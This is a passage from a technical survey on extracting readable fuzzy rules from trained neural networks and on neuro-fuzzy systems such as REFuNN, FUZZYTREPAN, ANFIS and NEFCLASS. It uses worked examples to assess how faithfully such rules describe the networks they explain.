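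Suppose the network chooses disease A and a physician asks why. The program works backwards from the output for A along the links that matter most. In an invented network, that output might have a weight of 4 from one hidden unit and 0.5 from another. The first hidden unit might in turn have weights of 3 from "enzyme is high", 2 from "bilirubin is high" (bilirubin is the pigment that causes jaundice) and 0.3 from "protein is low". Following the strong links gives:

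- If the enzyme is high and the bilirubin is high, then the disease is A.

Like MYCIN's answer to WHY, this rule concerns one decision about one patient, so the physician doesn't have to read a description of the whole network. But like Gallant's MACIE, the program builds the rule after the decision. It uses only the larger parts of the calculation, leaving out the second hidden unit and the protein level.

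Mitra and Pal (1996) set out the handling of missing facts in detail for a related program. It uses Kohonen's self-organising map, a grid of units whose weights come to resemble typical cases, in place of a multilayer perceptron. The program proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It gives a missing measurement the degree 0.5 for "low", "medium" and "high", and tags it as unknown.
2. For each unit, it adds up the contributions of the known and unknown inputs separately.
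3. If the unknown part is at least as large as the known part, it marks the unit's output as lacking meaningful information.
4. If essential facts are missing, it asks the user for them in order of importance, which it judges by the weights.

The tags matter because 0.5 is not neutral for a unit that adds up weighted inputs. If the weight on "enzyme is high" is 3, a blood test nobody has done would still add 1.5 to the total.

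Fuzzy inputs also let the user enter words, which is useful regardless of the quality of the rules. If the physician reports only that a value is low, the program uses the degrees 0.95, 0.6 and 0.02 for the three terms. It similarly converts "very low", "about 500" and "between 400 and 500".

### How well the network classified

Mitra and Kuncheva's medical test used data from 536 patients with hepatobiliary disorders. Each patient had nine biochemical tests, which gave the network 27 inputs, three for each test. Hayashi's fuzzy neural expert system also used nine biochemical tests, for four such disorders. Mitra and Kuncheva scored the network's first choice of disease and also checked whether its second choice was correct, which is useful if a physician wants a shortlist.

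They also compared the network with other classifiers on two artificial problems, each with two measurements and two classes separated by a wavy line. There were 200 training points and 1,000 test points in each. In one problem the points were spread almost evenly, and in the other they formed three clusters. The nearest-neighbour method in this table gives each new point the class of the closest training point:

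| Accuracy on test points | Even spread | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.2% | 86.0% |
| Fuzzy network, three terms per measurement | 92.8% | 86.7% |
| Fuzzy network after splitting one region | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.8% | 91.7% |

Replacing numbers with words did not reduce the network's accuracy. On the clusters, though, the network with three terms per measurement was much less accurate than the nearest-neighbour method. Mitra and Kuncheva then found that the most errors occurred where the first measurement was "high" and the second "medium", and divided that region into "low", "medium" and "high" again. This raised the accuracy on the clusters by almost eight points, but a rule may now need a phrase such as "at the low end of high".

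These figures describe the network's answers, but they don't show whether the rules it prints explain those answers. A network can be right about a patient even when its rule leaves out what decided the case.

### FuNN and its thresholds

Kasabov's method produces rules for the whole network rather than for one decision. FuNN, as described by Kasabov (1996), in *Learning fuzzy rules and approximate reasoning in fuzzy neural networks*, has five layers:

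1. The input layer has a node for each variable, such as petal length.
2. The condition layer has a node for each linguistic term on each variable, such as "petal length is large". Its output is the degree to which the term applies.
3. The rule layer consists of hidden units, each of which is supposed to stand for one rule.
4. The action layer has a node for each linguistic term on each output.
5. The output layer turns these terms back into a number.

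An engineer who already has some rules can build them in before training. A strong rule gets a total weight of 5 and a weak one a total of 1, divided equally among its conditions. The network can also start from random weights, but then the "rule layer" does not yet contain readable rules, because every condition node links to every hidden unit and nothing has picked out the two or three conditions each rule needs to be readable.

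Kasabov's REFuNN algorithm makes that selection. It uses only the three middle layers, with logistic units in the rule and action layers, and the degrees of membership come from fixed, evenly spaced triangles. Let N be the total input that should be enough to fire a rule node, and k the number of input variables. After training, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each action node, it keeps the links from rule nodes whose weights are above a threshold.
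2. For each of these rule nodes, it keeps the links from condition nodes whose weights are above a second threshold, for which Kasabov suggests N / k. With N = 5 and four variables, this is 1.25.
3. It writes the remaining links as weighted rules. The weight of each condition becomes its degree of importance, and the weight from the rule node to the action node becomes the certainty of the conclusion.
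4. It merges rules that have the same conditions and the same conclusion.
5. To get simple rules, it removes the numbers. A condition whose weight is greater than N could fire the node alone, so it also gets a rule to itself.

In Kasabov's example, a rule has two conditions, A with importance 8.3 and B with importance 1.2. With N = 5, it becomes two simple rules, "if A and B, then C" and "if A, then C". The algorithm can also include strongly negative weights as conditions with "not".

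The threshold is N / k because a rule has at most one condition for each variable. If all k conditions have at least that weight, together they can fire the node, so the algorithm joins them with "and". Kasabov called the connectives "vague, weak and loosely defined" and wrote that "and" here means mutual support between variables.

### What the discarded weights would have changed

Here is an example with invented weights. A rule node in an iris network has a weight of 3 on "petal length is large" and another 3 on "petal width is large". It has −1.2 on "sepal length is medium" and −1.2 on "sepal width is medium". Its bias is −2.5 and its other weights are zero. With a threshold of 1.25, only the petal conditions remain:

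- If the petal length is large and the petal width is large, then the rule fires.

Suppose we lower the threshold to 1 and allow "not". The rule then has two more conditions, that the sepal length is not medium and that the sepal width is not medium. The table compares the node with both versions for three flowers, using the minimum for "and":

| | Flower A | Flower B | Flower C |
|---|---|---|---|
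| Petal length and width large | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sepal length medium | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sepal width medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Node with all its weights | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Node with only the petal weights | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Simple rule with two conditions | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Simple rule with four conditions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On flower B, the two small weights add up to −2.4 and switch the node off, but the two-condition rule still fires at 0.6. Keeping the small weights corrects this but makes the rule wrong on flower C, where one medium sepal measurement barely affects the node but blocks the four-condition rule. Because the node adds up evidence while the rule takes the minimum of its conditions, no threshold makes the simple rule match the node on all three flowers.

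With the suggested threshold, the discarded weights can also matter a great deal. With evenly spaced triangles, the degrees of all the terms on one variable add up to 1. If every discarded weight lies between −N / k and N / k, the discarded weights on one variable can change the node's total by at most N / k, and those on all k variables by at most N, which should be enough to fire the node. The discarded weights could therefore almost fire a rule by themselves, or cancel one whose printed conditions are all met. Without the "not" option there is no such limit, because even large negative weights are discarded.

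Towell and Shavlik faced the same difficulty with light links, and retrained the thresholds of their units after deleting some of the links. REFuNN has no such step, although Kasabov pointed out that one can put the weighted rules into a new FuNN, set all the other links to zero and continue training. However, this would produce a different network from the one that needed explaining.

### The iris rules

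Kasabov trained FuNN on 120 of the 150 irises and tested it on the other 30, ten from each species. With three terms per variable, there were 12 condition nodes, six rule nodes and nine action nodes, connected by 126 weights (not counting biases). He set both thresholds to 2.0, which is higher than the 1.25 that his formula gives for N = 5. This left nine weighted rules. One of them is:

- If the sepal length is small (2.5) and the sepal width is small (4.2) and the petal length is large (8.8) and the petal width is large (10.8), then the possibility of *virginica* is large (8.3).

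The numbers show that the petals matter most, and a reader could see that at a glance from this rule. The rule is clearly better than a threshold of 137.5 cm.

Removing the numbers gives 14 simple rules, and this one now seems to require small sepals. With evenly spaced triangles, a sepal longer than 6.1 cm has zero membership in "small". Most *virginica* sepals are longer than that, so if "and" is computed as the minimum, the rule does not fire for most of the flowers it is supposed to recognise. Two of the other rules recognise them instead, "if the petal length is large" and "if the petal width is large", which exist because 8.8 and 10.8 are both greater than 5.

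Kasabov applied the simple rules with a standard fuzzy inference method and compared the results with the network's:

| | Number of simple rules | Correct | Wrong | Tied between two species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, three terms | | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| All rules, three terms | 14 | 27 | 1 | 2 |
| Rules about petals only, three terms | 11 | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Network, five terms | | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules, five terms | about 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

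Both networks classified every test flower correctly, so the rules' accuracy is also their fidelity to the networks, 90% with three terms and 100% with five. All the failures were *virginica* flowers. With only 30 test flowers, even perfect agreement would rule out only a disagreement rate above about 10%, assuming the flowers were a random sample.

Kasabov attributed the difference between three and five terms to the information lost in "cutting the weights", which a finer partition has to make up for. But the finer partition produces about 100 rules for 120 training examples, nearly one per flower, so reading the rules takes about as much effort as looking through the examples. The 11 rules about petals seem far more useful to a reader, even though they misclassify two flowers and leave a third tied between two species.

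Some of the 100 rules are also misleading when read alone. One is that if the sepal width is small, the possibility of *virginica* is very large. With five evenly spaced terms, "small" is centred on 2.6 cm. *Versicolor* sepals average about 2.8 cm and *virginica* sepals about 3.0 cm, so the condition fits *versicolor* better. The complete rule base still classifies the test flowers correctly because other rules, such as those about medium petals, counteract this one.

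### Other methods of this kind

By 2000 there were enough such methods for Mitra and Hayashi to attempt an exhaustive survey, *Neuro-fuzzy rule generation* (2000). In their view, rules give users some insight into what a network has learned, and fuzzy sets help put those rules in a more natural form.

The methods differ in what they fix before training, and Kasabov distinguished three kinds. The first fixes the membership functions and trains the network on membership degrees, as REFuNN does. The second starts with given membership functions but adjusts them during training. The third also learns the number and shape of the functions. With fixed functions, "large" means the same in every rule, but the functions the designer chose may not suit the problem.

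Other researchers changed the network to make its weights easier to read. Mitra and Pal (1994), in *Logical operation based fuzzy MLP for classification and rule generation*, replaced the weighted sum and the logistic curve with units that compute a fuzzy "and" or "or". This addresses the cause of the problem with flower C, where a unit that adds up evidence was treated as an "and". Mitra, De and Pal (1997), in *Knowledge-based fuzzy MLP for classification and rule generation*, instead based the starting weights on what the data already showed about the classes, and gave the network hidden units for each class and for its complement.

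Pal, Mitra and Mitra went further in *Rough-Fuzzy MLP*, using a genetic algorithm to evolve a compact network by breeding and selecting candidates over many generations. They built it from smaller networks based on rules from rough sets, a technique for finding which features are enough to tell cases apart. They aimed for a minimum number of rules with high certainty. If most links are absent from the start, there are fewer small weights to discard, so the printed rules leave less out. But this only helps people who can design and train the network themselves. A hospital that has bought a finished network with thousands of small weights still has to decide which to ignore.

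## Fitting fuzzy rules to a network's answers

A hospital whose trained network has thousands of small weights can also use pedagogical extraction, which explains the network without examining its weights. Craven and Shavlik did this with crisp questions in TREPAN. In the fuzzy version, the hospital looks for fuzzy rules that match the network's recorded answers, so nobody has to decide which weights to ignore. But the rules can reflect only the cases on which someone ran the network.

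### From answers to rules

Suppose the hospital's network chooses between an adult's and a child's dose of a drug, given a patient's age and weight. Extraction then takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of cases.
2. Run the network on each case and record its answer.
3. Choose linguistic terms and find the conclusions that best fit the recorded answers.
4. Measure the rules' fidelity on other cases.

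Step 3 can be simple counting. Let "young" apply fully up to the age of 8 and fall in a straight line to 0 at 16, and let "older" be its complement. Here are five patients from the hospital's records:

| Age | Weight | Network's answer | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 kg | child's dose | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 29 kg | child's dose | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 36 kg | child's dose | 0.625 | 0.375 |
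| 13 | 46 kg | adult dose | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 17 | 62 kg | adult dose | 0 | 1 |

Under "young", the child's dose collects 1 + 0.875 + 0.625 = 2.5 and the adult dose only 0.375. Under "older", the adult dose wins by 1.625 to 0.5. This gives two rules:

- If the patient is young, then give the child's dose.
- If the patient is older, then give the adult dose.

If the rule with the higher firing strength sets the dose, the dose changes at age 12, and the rules give the same answer as the network for all five patients.

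### Typical cases and invented ones

This network does not use age, and outputs the adult dose for anyone who weighs more than 40 kg. The rules about age work because weight rises with age in most children. They fail for an 11-year-old who weighs 58 kg, who gets the adult dose from the network, and for a 15-year-old who weighs 34 kg, who gets the child's dose. If one patient in a hundred is like these two, the rules have a fidelity of 99%, and a test on 50 more patients will probably include none like them.

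The hospital could instead invent cases, drawing ages evenly from 4 to 20 and, independently, weights from 15 to 75 kg. On these cases, the rules about age would agree with the network only half the time, no better than chance. Fitting new rules to the invented cases would show that weight determines the network's answer.

Invented cases can mislead too. Suppose the network happens to have learned to choose the child's dose for anyone under six who weighs more than 60 kg. Hardly any such patients exist, but they make up 3% of the invented ones. A program designed to maximise fidelity would therefore gain three percentage points by adding a rule about them, and the hospital's staff would have to read a rule that almost never applies. A compromise is to start from real patients and change one measurement at a time by a plausible amount. This would still show that age makes no difference, while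 keeping the cases realistic.

### A tree with fuzzy questions

TREPAN faces this problem because it draws each feature separately. Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec (1999) extended TREPAN in *Extracting fuzzy symbolic representation from artificial neural networks*. Their program, FUZZYTREPAN, grows a fuzzy decision tree instead of a crisp one and uses additional heuristics (rules of thumb) when generating artificial cases. They tested it on popular machine learning benchmarks.

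In a crisp tree, each case follows a single path, but in a fuzzy tree it can follow several at once. Take a tree for two species of iris that first asks about petal length. The "short" branch ends with the output 0. The "long" branch asks about petal width and ends with 0.3 for "narrow" and 1 for "wide". A certain flower is long to degree 0.6 and short to degree 0.4, and equally narrow and wide. If we multiply the degrees along each path, the three paths get weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the output is

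0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.39

Each path is a fuzzy rule, such as "if the petal is long and the petal is wide, then the output is 1". The weights add up to 1, so this tree is a Takagi-Sugeno system. The tree tests width only where width matters, unlike a system with a rule for every combination of terms.

Fuzzy branches also complicate generating cases for a particular part of the tree, because a case can belong to a branch only partly. If a flower's petal is long to degree 0.1, it is unclear how much, if at all, that flower should influence the choice of the next question on the "long" branch. The usual solution is to weight each case by its degree, so this flower would count as a tenth of a case.

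### Rules about the system behind the network

A group in Granada used networks for a different purpose, which was to find fuzzy rules that describe a system from examples of its inputs and outputs. Benítez, Blanco and colleagues (1996) presented this work in *Neural methods for obtaining fuzzy rules* and called their procedure empirical. The paper added a version that, unlike their earlier one, didn't require someone to fix the linguistic terms beforehand. In *New aspects on extraction of fuzzy rules using neural networks*, Benítez, Blanco and colleagues (1998) then adjusted the terms separately within each rule and extracted local rules from distributed networks. They also used rules to give a meaning to the classes produced by a classification that had none defined in advance.

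Here the network is a tool and the rules describe the system that produced the data, so the rules' accuracy matters rather than their fidelity to the network. Adjusting the terms within each rule therefore makes sense, because it can bring the rules closer to the data. But "high" may then mean something different in each rule, as happened to "hot" when training moved the units of a radial basis network.

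Holena (2005), in *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data*, described extraction more formally, as transforming a network's architecture and parameters into logical rules of a prescribed kind. He remarked that the existing methods for fuzzy rules all relied on specialised networks, which are of little use to someone who already has an ordinary one. This is true of many methods in this literature, including his own main example, in which each hidden unit computes the degree to which one condition holds and training adjusts the fuzzy sets directly. It is not true of all of them, since FUZZYTREPAN uses a trained network's answers and the 1997 translation with the interactive-or covers ordinary logistic networks.

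Holena also asked whether one could transform an ordinary network with continuous units into formulas of fuzzy logic, to any required precision. In principle one can:

1. Replace each unit's smooth curve with a series of straight segments that stays close to it. The whole network then computes a function made of flat pieces.
2. Round the coefficients of these pieces to fractions.
3. Apply a theorem of fuzzy logic by which every such function from degrees to degrees is the truth value of some formula, and whose proof shows how to construct the formula.

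In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, "or" adds two degrees of truth, up to a maximum of 1. If "the room is warm" is true to degree 0.3, then "the room is warm or the room is warm" is true to degree 0.6. The logic can therefore express a slope of 2 exactly by repeating a condition, although people don't normally talk that way.

The algorithm also takes too long to run. Holena found that some steps take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This is 256 for n = 3 and about 4 billion for n = 5. He concluded that the algorithm wasn't a practical alternative without simplifications. Pedagogical methods avoid these long running times by checking agreement only on a sample of cases.

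### How closely recent rules follow a model

Tekin (2026), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers*, measured this agreement on a wide range of data. The rules describe a whole model rather than one decision, and they come from the model's predictions on ordinary training data, without invented cases. The method extends the counting in the dose example and derives from one that Wang and Mendel published in 1992:

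1. For each feature, a small decision tree finds the values at which the model's predictions tend to change. The method centres the terms "low", "medium" and "high" on the ranges between these values.
2. It keeps the four to seven features that tell most about the predictions.
3. It turns every combination of terms into a candidate rule (2,187 of them for seven features) and gives each rule the class with the largest total firing strength. The winning class's share of the total is the rule's confidence.
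4. It drops rules with low confidence or little support in the data, and removes conditions that make almost no difference.
5. For a new case, each rule votes for its class with a weight of its firing strength times the square of its confidence.

Tekin applied this to neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees on 12 classification data sets. Using cases held back from training, Tekin compared it with two crisp methods: a decision tree fitted to the model's predictions, and Anchors, which finds a crisp rule for one prediction at a time.

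| Method | Average fidelity | Cases with an explanation | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 88.9% | almost 100% | 176 rules |
| Decision tree | 90.0% | 100% | 17 leaves |
| Anchors | 96.3% | 22.8% | one rule per prediction |

The fuzzy rules and the tree do about equally well, and Tekin's statistical test supports a true difference of less than five points. The tree has far fewer parts, but most of the 176 rules add little. For random forests, a selection of rules covering 95% of the cases had a median of four rules per data set and still reached a fidelity of 87.3%. These percentages are hard to judge without a baseline. In the data on credit card defaults, 78% of customers belong to one class, so a single rule that always predicts that class would probably agree with a good model at least three-quarters of the time.

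How "and" was computed affected fidelity more than any other single choice. On five data sets, using the product instead of the minimum raised fidelity by 11.3 percentage points, while moving the terms to where the predictions change raised it by about two.

Fidelity fell to 73.6% on artificial data in which the class depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, much like the "exactly one" function. The random forest that the rules were meant to describe was right on 98.7% of these cases. The trouble starts in step 1, which looks at one input at a time. Both classes are equally common at any value of the first input, so the predictions don't tend to change at any particular value. The terms can then end up anywhere, and a "medium" term that straddles zero mixes both classes.

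Fuzzy rules can express this function perfectly well. Give each input only "negative" and "positive", with degrees that add up to 1 and cross at zero, and write one rule for each of the four combinations. If the inputs are positive to degrees a and b, the rules for "same sign" lead those for "different sign" by

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) − a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

which is above zero exactly when both inputs have the same sign. So four rules would have perfect fidelity, but the method has no way to find them.

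It also has more trouble with numerical predictions. On California house prices, the rules accounted for 42% of the variation in the model's output, compared with 84% for the tree. Each rule outputs a fixed number, which Tekin suggests replacing with a linear formula, as Takagi-Sugeno systems allow.

Several rules usually fire at once, so Tekin also used their disagreement as a warning that the model might be wrong. Given a random mistake and a random correct answer from the model, the rules disagree more about the mistake 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using the model's own probabilities instead identifies the mistake 77% of the time. Tekin defends the method by saying that the rules show which conditions favour different answers, which a probability can't do.

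### Coverage and confidence in place of fidelity

Not every recent method reports how often its rules agree with the model. *Fuzzy Rules for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions (FuzRED)* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, first picks about 20 important features with SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from the inputs. It then fits two or three fuzzy sets to each feature and searches for rules with at most three conditions. Each rule is meant to explain individual decisions, and the full set of rules is meant to explain the model as a whole.

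One test used a network that recognises spam with 89% accuracy. A set of 96 rules covered 92.4% of the test emails. For a second network, which detects phishing links, 52 rules covered 97.2%. FuzRED took less than two minutes on each task. Anchors produced more than 500 distinct rules for each task and took 16 hours on the first and 72 hours on the second, though it seemed to use only one processor core.

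A case counts as covered if at least one rule matches both its features and its class. Another rule may match the same features and give the opposite class, so coverage is at best an upper limit on fidelity. A case may also be covered by a rule that is barely informative. In one published set of 67 spam rules, the last rule classifies an email with few dollar signs and no long run of capitals as not spam. The rule's confidence is 62%, and its support implies that its conditions hold for about 94% of the emails. But 61% of all emails in the data are not spam, so the rule hardly improves on guessing "not spam" every time.

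Under other, more specific rules, an email in which "george" or "hp" is high is never spam, because the people who collected the data worked at Hewlett-Packard and one of them was called George. These rules are sensible, but they could have come directly from the emails, without a network.

The linguistic terms also hide a misunderstanding about units. *Fuzzy Rules for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions (FuzRED)* treats the features as word counts, so that "george" counts as high from 14 occurrences, and criticises Anchors for arbitrary thresholds such as 0.05 dollar signs. The features in this data set are percentages, so 0.05 means one dollar sign in 2,000 characters, which is a reasonable dividing line. Readers could notice the error from the number 0.05, but "high" would have sounded right in either unit.

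FuzRED's third test explained a simulated robot that had to visit a red, a blue and a yellow box in that order. Here the rules clearly describe the model's behaviour, since their conclusions are its movements. Two of them are:

- If the target is the blue box and the red box is in view, then turn left.
- If the target is the blue box and the blue box is in view, then move forward.

The first rule makes sense because the robot has just reached the red box and has to get around it. Both rules have a confidence of 100%, but they give different movements when both boxes are in view, so that can hardly ever have happened in the data. The data came from ten runs in which the robot completed its task, and these two rules don't determine what it would do if it faced both boxes.

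Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules*, applied fuzzy rules to CLIP, a network that doesn't classify anything by itself. CLIP turns texts and images into lists of 512 numbers, called embeddings, so that matching texts and images get similar lists. The researchers grouped the embeddings of a collection of texts into three or four clusters, then looked for rules that predict a text's cluster from four measures of its tone, including how positive and how subjective it is.

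On 51 comments by stroke patients about their exercises, the rules gave the right cluster 64% to 70% of the time on average. On film reviews they were right only 36% of the time, and gradient boosting, a much more flexible method, reached 40%. This suggests that a review's tone has little to do with its place among the embeddings, and that better rules about tone would not have helped. The researchers then kept only the 1,000 reviews closest to one randomly chosen review, and accuracy rose to between 44% and 47%. The clinical rules therefore describe the whole collection of comments, while the later film rules describe only the reviews close to the chosen one. Both sets of accuracy figures measure agreement with the clusters, which are a coarse summary of what the network computes.

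### What answers alone can show

Tekin's sample explanation for an auditor concerns a 22-year-old defendant with five earlier offences. It begins "This defendant was predicted to recidivate because" and continues with the conditions of the rules that fired. (The published firing strengths can't all be right. "Many earlier offences" fires at 0.78, but "low age and many earlier offences" at 0.82, and with the product an extra condition can never raise a rule's firing strength.)

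Fitting rules to a network's answers does not justify saying that the network gave an answer "because" of a rule. The rules about age would attribute a child's dose to the child's age, although the network ignores age. Tekin argues that such rules are useful because they can reveal that a model relies on race. A rule that mentions race is a good reason to investigate, but the model may instead be using something correlated with race. An auditor can check this from the model's answers alone by changing only the defendant's recorded race and running the model again. If the prediction changes, the model uses race.

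No such experiment shows how the network arrives at its output. An engineer who wants to correct the quirk about heavy five-year-olds can't learn from the rules which units cause it. If nobody has tested the network on such a patient, the quirk won't appear in the recorded answers, though it is still present in the weights, which are hard to read.

Defenders of pedagogical extraction can reply that users need to predict the network's behaviour. A nurse who wants to know which dose the network will suggest gains nothing from a description of its hidden units, and fidelity measures how often the rules predict that dose correctly. This reply holds as long as her patients resemble the ones in the test. But she can run the network for a patient in front of her, so she needs the rules for patients she has not yet seen, for example when the hospital is deciding whether to use the network in another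 department. In a clinic for childhood obesity, the rules about age would be wrong for many patients, even with the same rules and the same network.

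## Networks built as fuzzy rule bases

The designer of a neuro-fuzzy system writes a fuzzy rule base, perhaps with rough guesses for its numbers, then treats it as a network and trains it on examples. Each unit computes part of a rule, such as a degree of membership or a firing strength, and training adjusts the membership functions and the conclusions. Rule extraction, by contrast, starts with a network trained without any rules in mind. Because the trained rules of a neuro-fuzzy system are the model itself, nobody has to measure their fidelity to a separate network or decide which small weights to ignore.

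This is possible because gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, works with any formula that varies smoothly with its adjustable numbers, not just with logistic units. It calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error, then moves every number slightly to reduce the error. Jang and Sun pointed out that fuzzy rule bases can be trained this way. In their account of common practice, the designer uses knowledge of the problem to choose the inputs, the linguistic terms and the number of rules, and the numbers are then fitted to the data.

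### ANFIS, layer by layer

The best-known neuro-fuzzy system is ANFIS, which Jang introduced in *ANFIS: Adaptive-Network-Based Fuzzy Inference System* (1993). It is a Takagi-Sugeno system whose conclusions are usually linear formulas. Here are two rules for a fan, with the temperature T in °C and the humidity H in percent:

- If the temperature is mild and the humidity is low, then the fan speed is T + 0.2H − 15.
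- If the temperature is hot and the humidity is high, then the fan speed is 2T + 0.4H − 10.

ANFIS computes the output in five layers:

1. Each unit in the first layer computes the degree of one linguistic term. A common choice is the bell function 1 / (1 + |(x − m) / a|²ᵇ), where m is the centre, a is the distance from the centre at which the degree has fallen to 0.5, and b controls how steeply it falls.
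2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies the degrees in one rule, which gives the firing strengths f₁ and f₂.
3. The third layer divides each firing strength by their total, so that each rule gets a share, s₁ = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂) and s₂ = f₂ / (f₁ + f₂).
4. The fourth layer multiplies each share by its rule's conclusion, s₁(p₁T + q₁H + r₁) and s₂(p₂T + q₂H + r₂).
5. The single unit in the fifth layer adds these up.

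Suppose "mild" has its centre at 20 °C and a = 5, "hot" is at 30 °C with a = 10, "low" humidity is at 30% with a = 10, and "high" humidity is at 70% with a = 20. Let b be 1 throughout. In a room at 25 °C and 50% humidity, the layers give:

| Layer | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Temperature | mild: 0.5 | hot: 0.8 |
| 1. Humidity | low: 0.2 | high: 0.5 |
| 2. Firing strength | 0.1 | 0.4 |
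| 3. Share | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4. Share × conclusion | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.8 × 60 = 48 |

The fifth layer adds 4 and 48, so the fan runs at 52.

### Training in two halves

This small system has 18 adjustable numbers, 12 in the four membership functions and 6 in the conclusions. ANFIS trains the two groups differently because the numbers in the conclusions are much easier to find.

With the membership functions held fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the six numbers in the conclusions. If the fan should have run at 56 in this room, the example gives the equation

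5p₁ + 10q₁ + 0.2r₁ + 20p₂ + 40q₂ + 0.8r₂ = 56

where 5 is the first rule's share times the temperature, and so on. Every training example adds another equation. There are normally far more equations than unknowns, so no solution satisfies all of them, but the method of least squares finds the values with the smallest total squared error in a single calculation.

Least squares can't find the centres and widths because they are inside the bell functions. ANFIS holds the conclusions fixed and adjusts them by gradient descent. For example, with the conclusions above, moving the centre of "hot" from 30 to 29 °C would raise the second rule's share to 0.81 and the fan's speed to 52.5, a little closer to 56. ANFIS then returns to least squares and continues to alternate between the two methods.

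Jang and Sun listed several other ways to combine least squares and gradient descent. The one that needs the least computation applies least squares once and leaves the membership functions fixed, so "hot" keeps the meaning its designer gave it. Gradient descent can move the membership function for "hot" to reduce the error, even if the word no longer fits.

### Predicting a chaotic series

Jang's main test of prediction used the Mackey-Glass equation, which began as a model of how the body regulates its blood cells:

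dx/dt = 0.2x(t − τ) / (1 + x(t − τ)¹⁰) − 0.1x(t)

The series' rate of change depends on its present value and its value τ time units earlier. With τ = 17, as in Jang's test, the series goes up and down without settling into a fixed cycle. MathWorks' *Predict Chaotic Time-Series Using ANFIS*, a worked example for the company's software, uses the same equation and notes that the series is highly sensitive to its starting conditions.

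Jang used ANFIS to predict the value six steps ahead from four inputs: the present value and those 6, 12 and 18 steps earlier. Each input had two linguistic terms, which gave 2⁴ = 16 rules. The eight membership functions had three adjustable numbers each and the 16 conclusions had five each, for a total of 24 + 80 = 104. Jang trained the system on 500 points and tested it on the next 500. The root-mean-square error was 0.0016 in training and 0.0015 in the test.

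He compared it with five other methods, taking most of their results from earlier work. The errors here are fractions of the series' standard deviation:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| ANFIS | 0.007 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.02 |
| Sixth-order polynomial | 0.04 |
| Cascade-correlation network, which adds hidden units as it trains | 0.06 |
| Autoregressive model, a weighted sum of past values | 0.19 |
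| Linear prediction | 0.55 |

The two networks were also larger, with about 540 and 693 parameters. So using a rule base did not reduce accuracy here, although the series was computed from an equation and had no noise. Real measurements would have been a harder test.

Jang's rules refer to quantities with a clear meaning, such as the value of the series 12 steps ago, so a reader can work out which rules apply at a given moment. But each rule's conclusion is a formula with five coefficients, and the prediction blends up to 16 of these formulas. A reader who didn't already know the Mackey-Glass equation would not learn it from the rules, or learn that its delay is 17.

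The number of rules is a more serious limit. Jang and Sun gave the example of ten inputs with two terms each, which need 1,024 rules and, if the conclusions are linear, 11,264 coefficients. One alternative is to divide the input space as a decision tree does, but Jang and Sun warned that the resulting fuzzy sets usually don't correspond to words such as "small" or "big". Another is to place a limited number of rules only where data occur, and each rule may then have its own fuzzy sets.

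### NEFCLASS and shared words

The designer of an ANFIS decides whether its rules share fuzzy sets. In Jang's grid of 16 rules, each term appears in eight of them. In the fan example, each rule has its own terms, so a designer could give two rules different versions of "hot". NEFCLASS, a neuro-fuzzy classifier that the German computer scientists Detlef Nauck and Rudolf Kruse introduced in 1995, prevents this by requiring all links that carry the same term for the same input to have the same membership function. If training changes "large" in one rule, it changes in every rule that uses it for that input.

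NEFCLASS also finds its own rules. The designer divides each input into a few overlapping triangles, and the program goes through the training examples. Suppose a *versicolor* iris has a petal length that is medium to degree 0.8 and large to degree 0.2, and a petal width that is medium to degree 0.6 and small to degree 0.4. The program takes the best-fitting term for each input and, unless it already has a rule with these conditions, adds:

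- If the petal length is medium and the petal width is medium, then the flower is *versicolor*.

NEFCLASS then keeps only the rules that perform best, up to a limit the designer sets, and adjusts the triangles. It uses the minimum for "and", so this rule fires at 0.6 for the flower above. If the rule should have fired more strongly, the program changes only the term with the lowest degree, "medium" petal width, by moving or widening its triangle. The minimum doesn't vary smoothly where two degrees are equal, which is one reason NEFCLASS uses this simple procedure instead of gradient descent.

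When rules share words, a change that helps one rule may harm another. In *Obtaining interpretable fuzzy classification rules from medical data*, Nauck and Kruse (1999) reported results on the Wisconsin breast cancer data that suggest this harm can be small. NEFCLASS classified about 95% of samples correctly in tenfold cross-validation, using about two rules with five or six conditions each. Decision trees and an ordinary neural network did about equally well. Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s that separates the classes by a weighted sum, reached about 96%, so a neural network has little to offer on this problem.

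The rules resemble MYCIN's much more than ANFIS's rules do. Their conditions describe in words the cell features that a pathologist rates by eye, and their conclusions are diagnoses rather than formulas. The program also reaches its answer by running these rules, which Gallant's program did not do.

### From named inputs to learned features

ANFIS and NEFCLASS work on measurements that people chose and named. An image has only pixels, and "if pixel 312 is dark" is a condition of little use. Modern image classifiers therefore begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture and combine the results over many stages into a list of numbers, called features. A final classifier uses these features to assign the image to a class. In *DCNFIS*, Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues (2023) replaced that final classifier with a modified version of ANFIS and trained the whole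 network together.

DCNFIS has one rule for each class, and each rule has one condition for each feature. Multiplying so many degrees of membership would give numbers too small to compute with, so the network adds their logarithms instead. For class i and features x₁, x₂, …, the score is

ζᵢ = Σⱼ [−½βᵢⱼ(xⱼ − μᵢⱼ)²] + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

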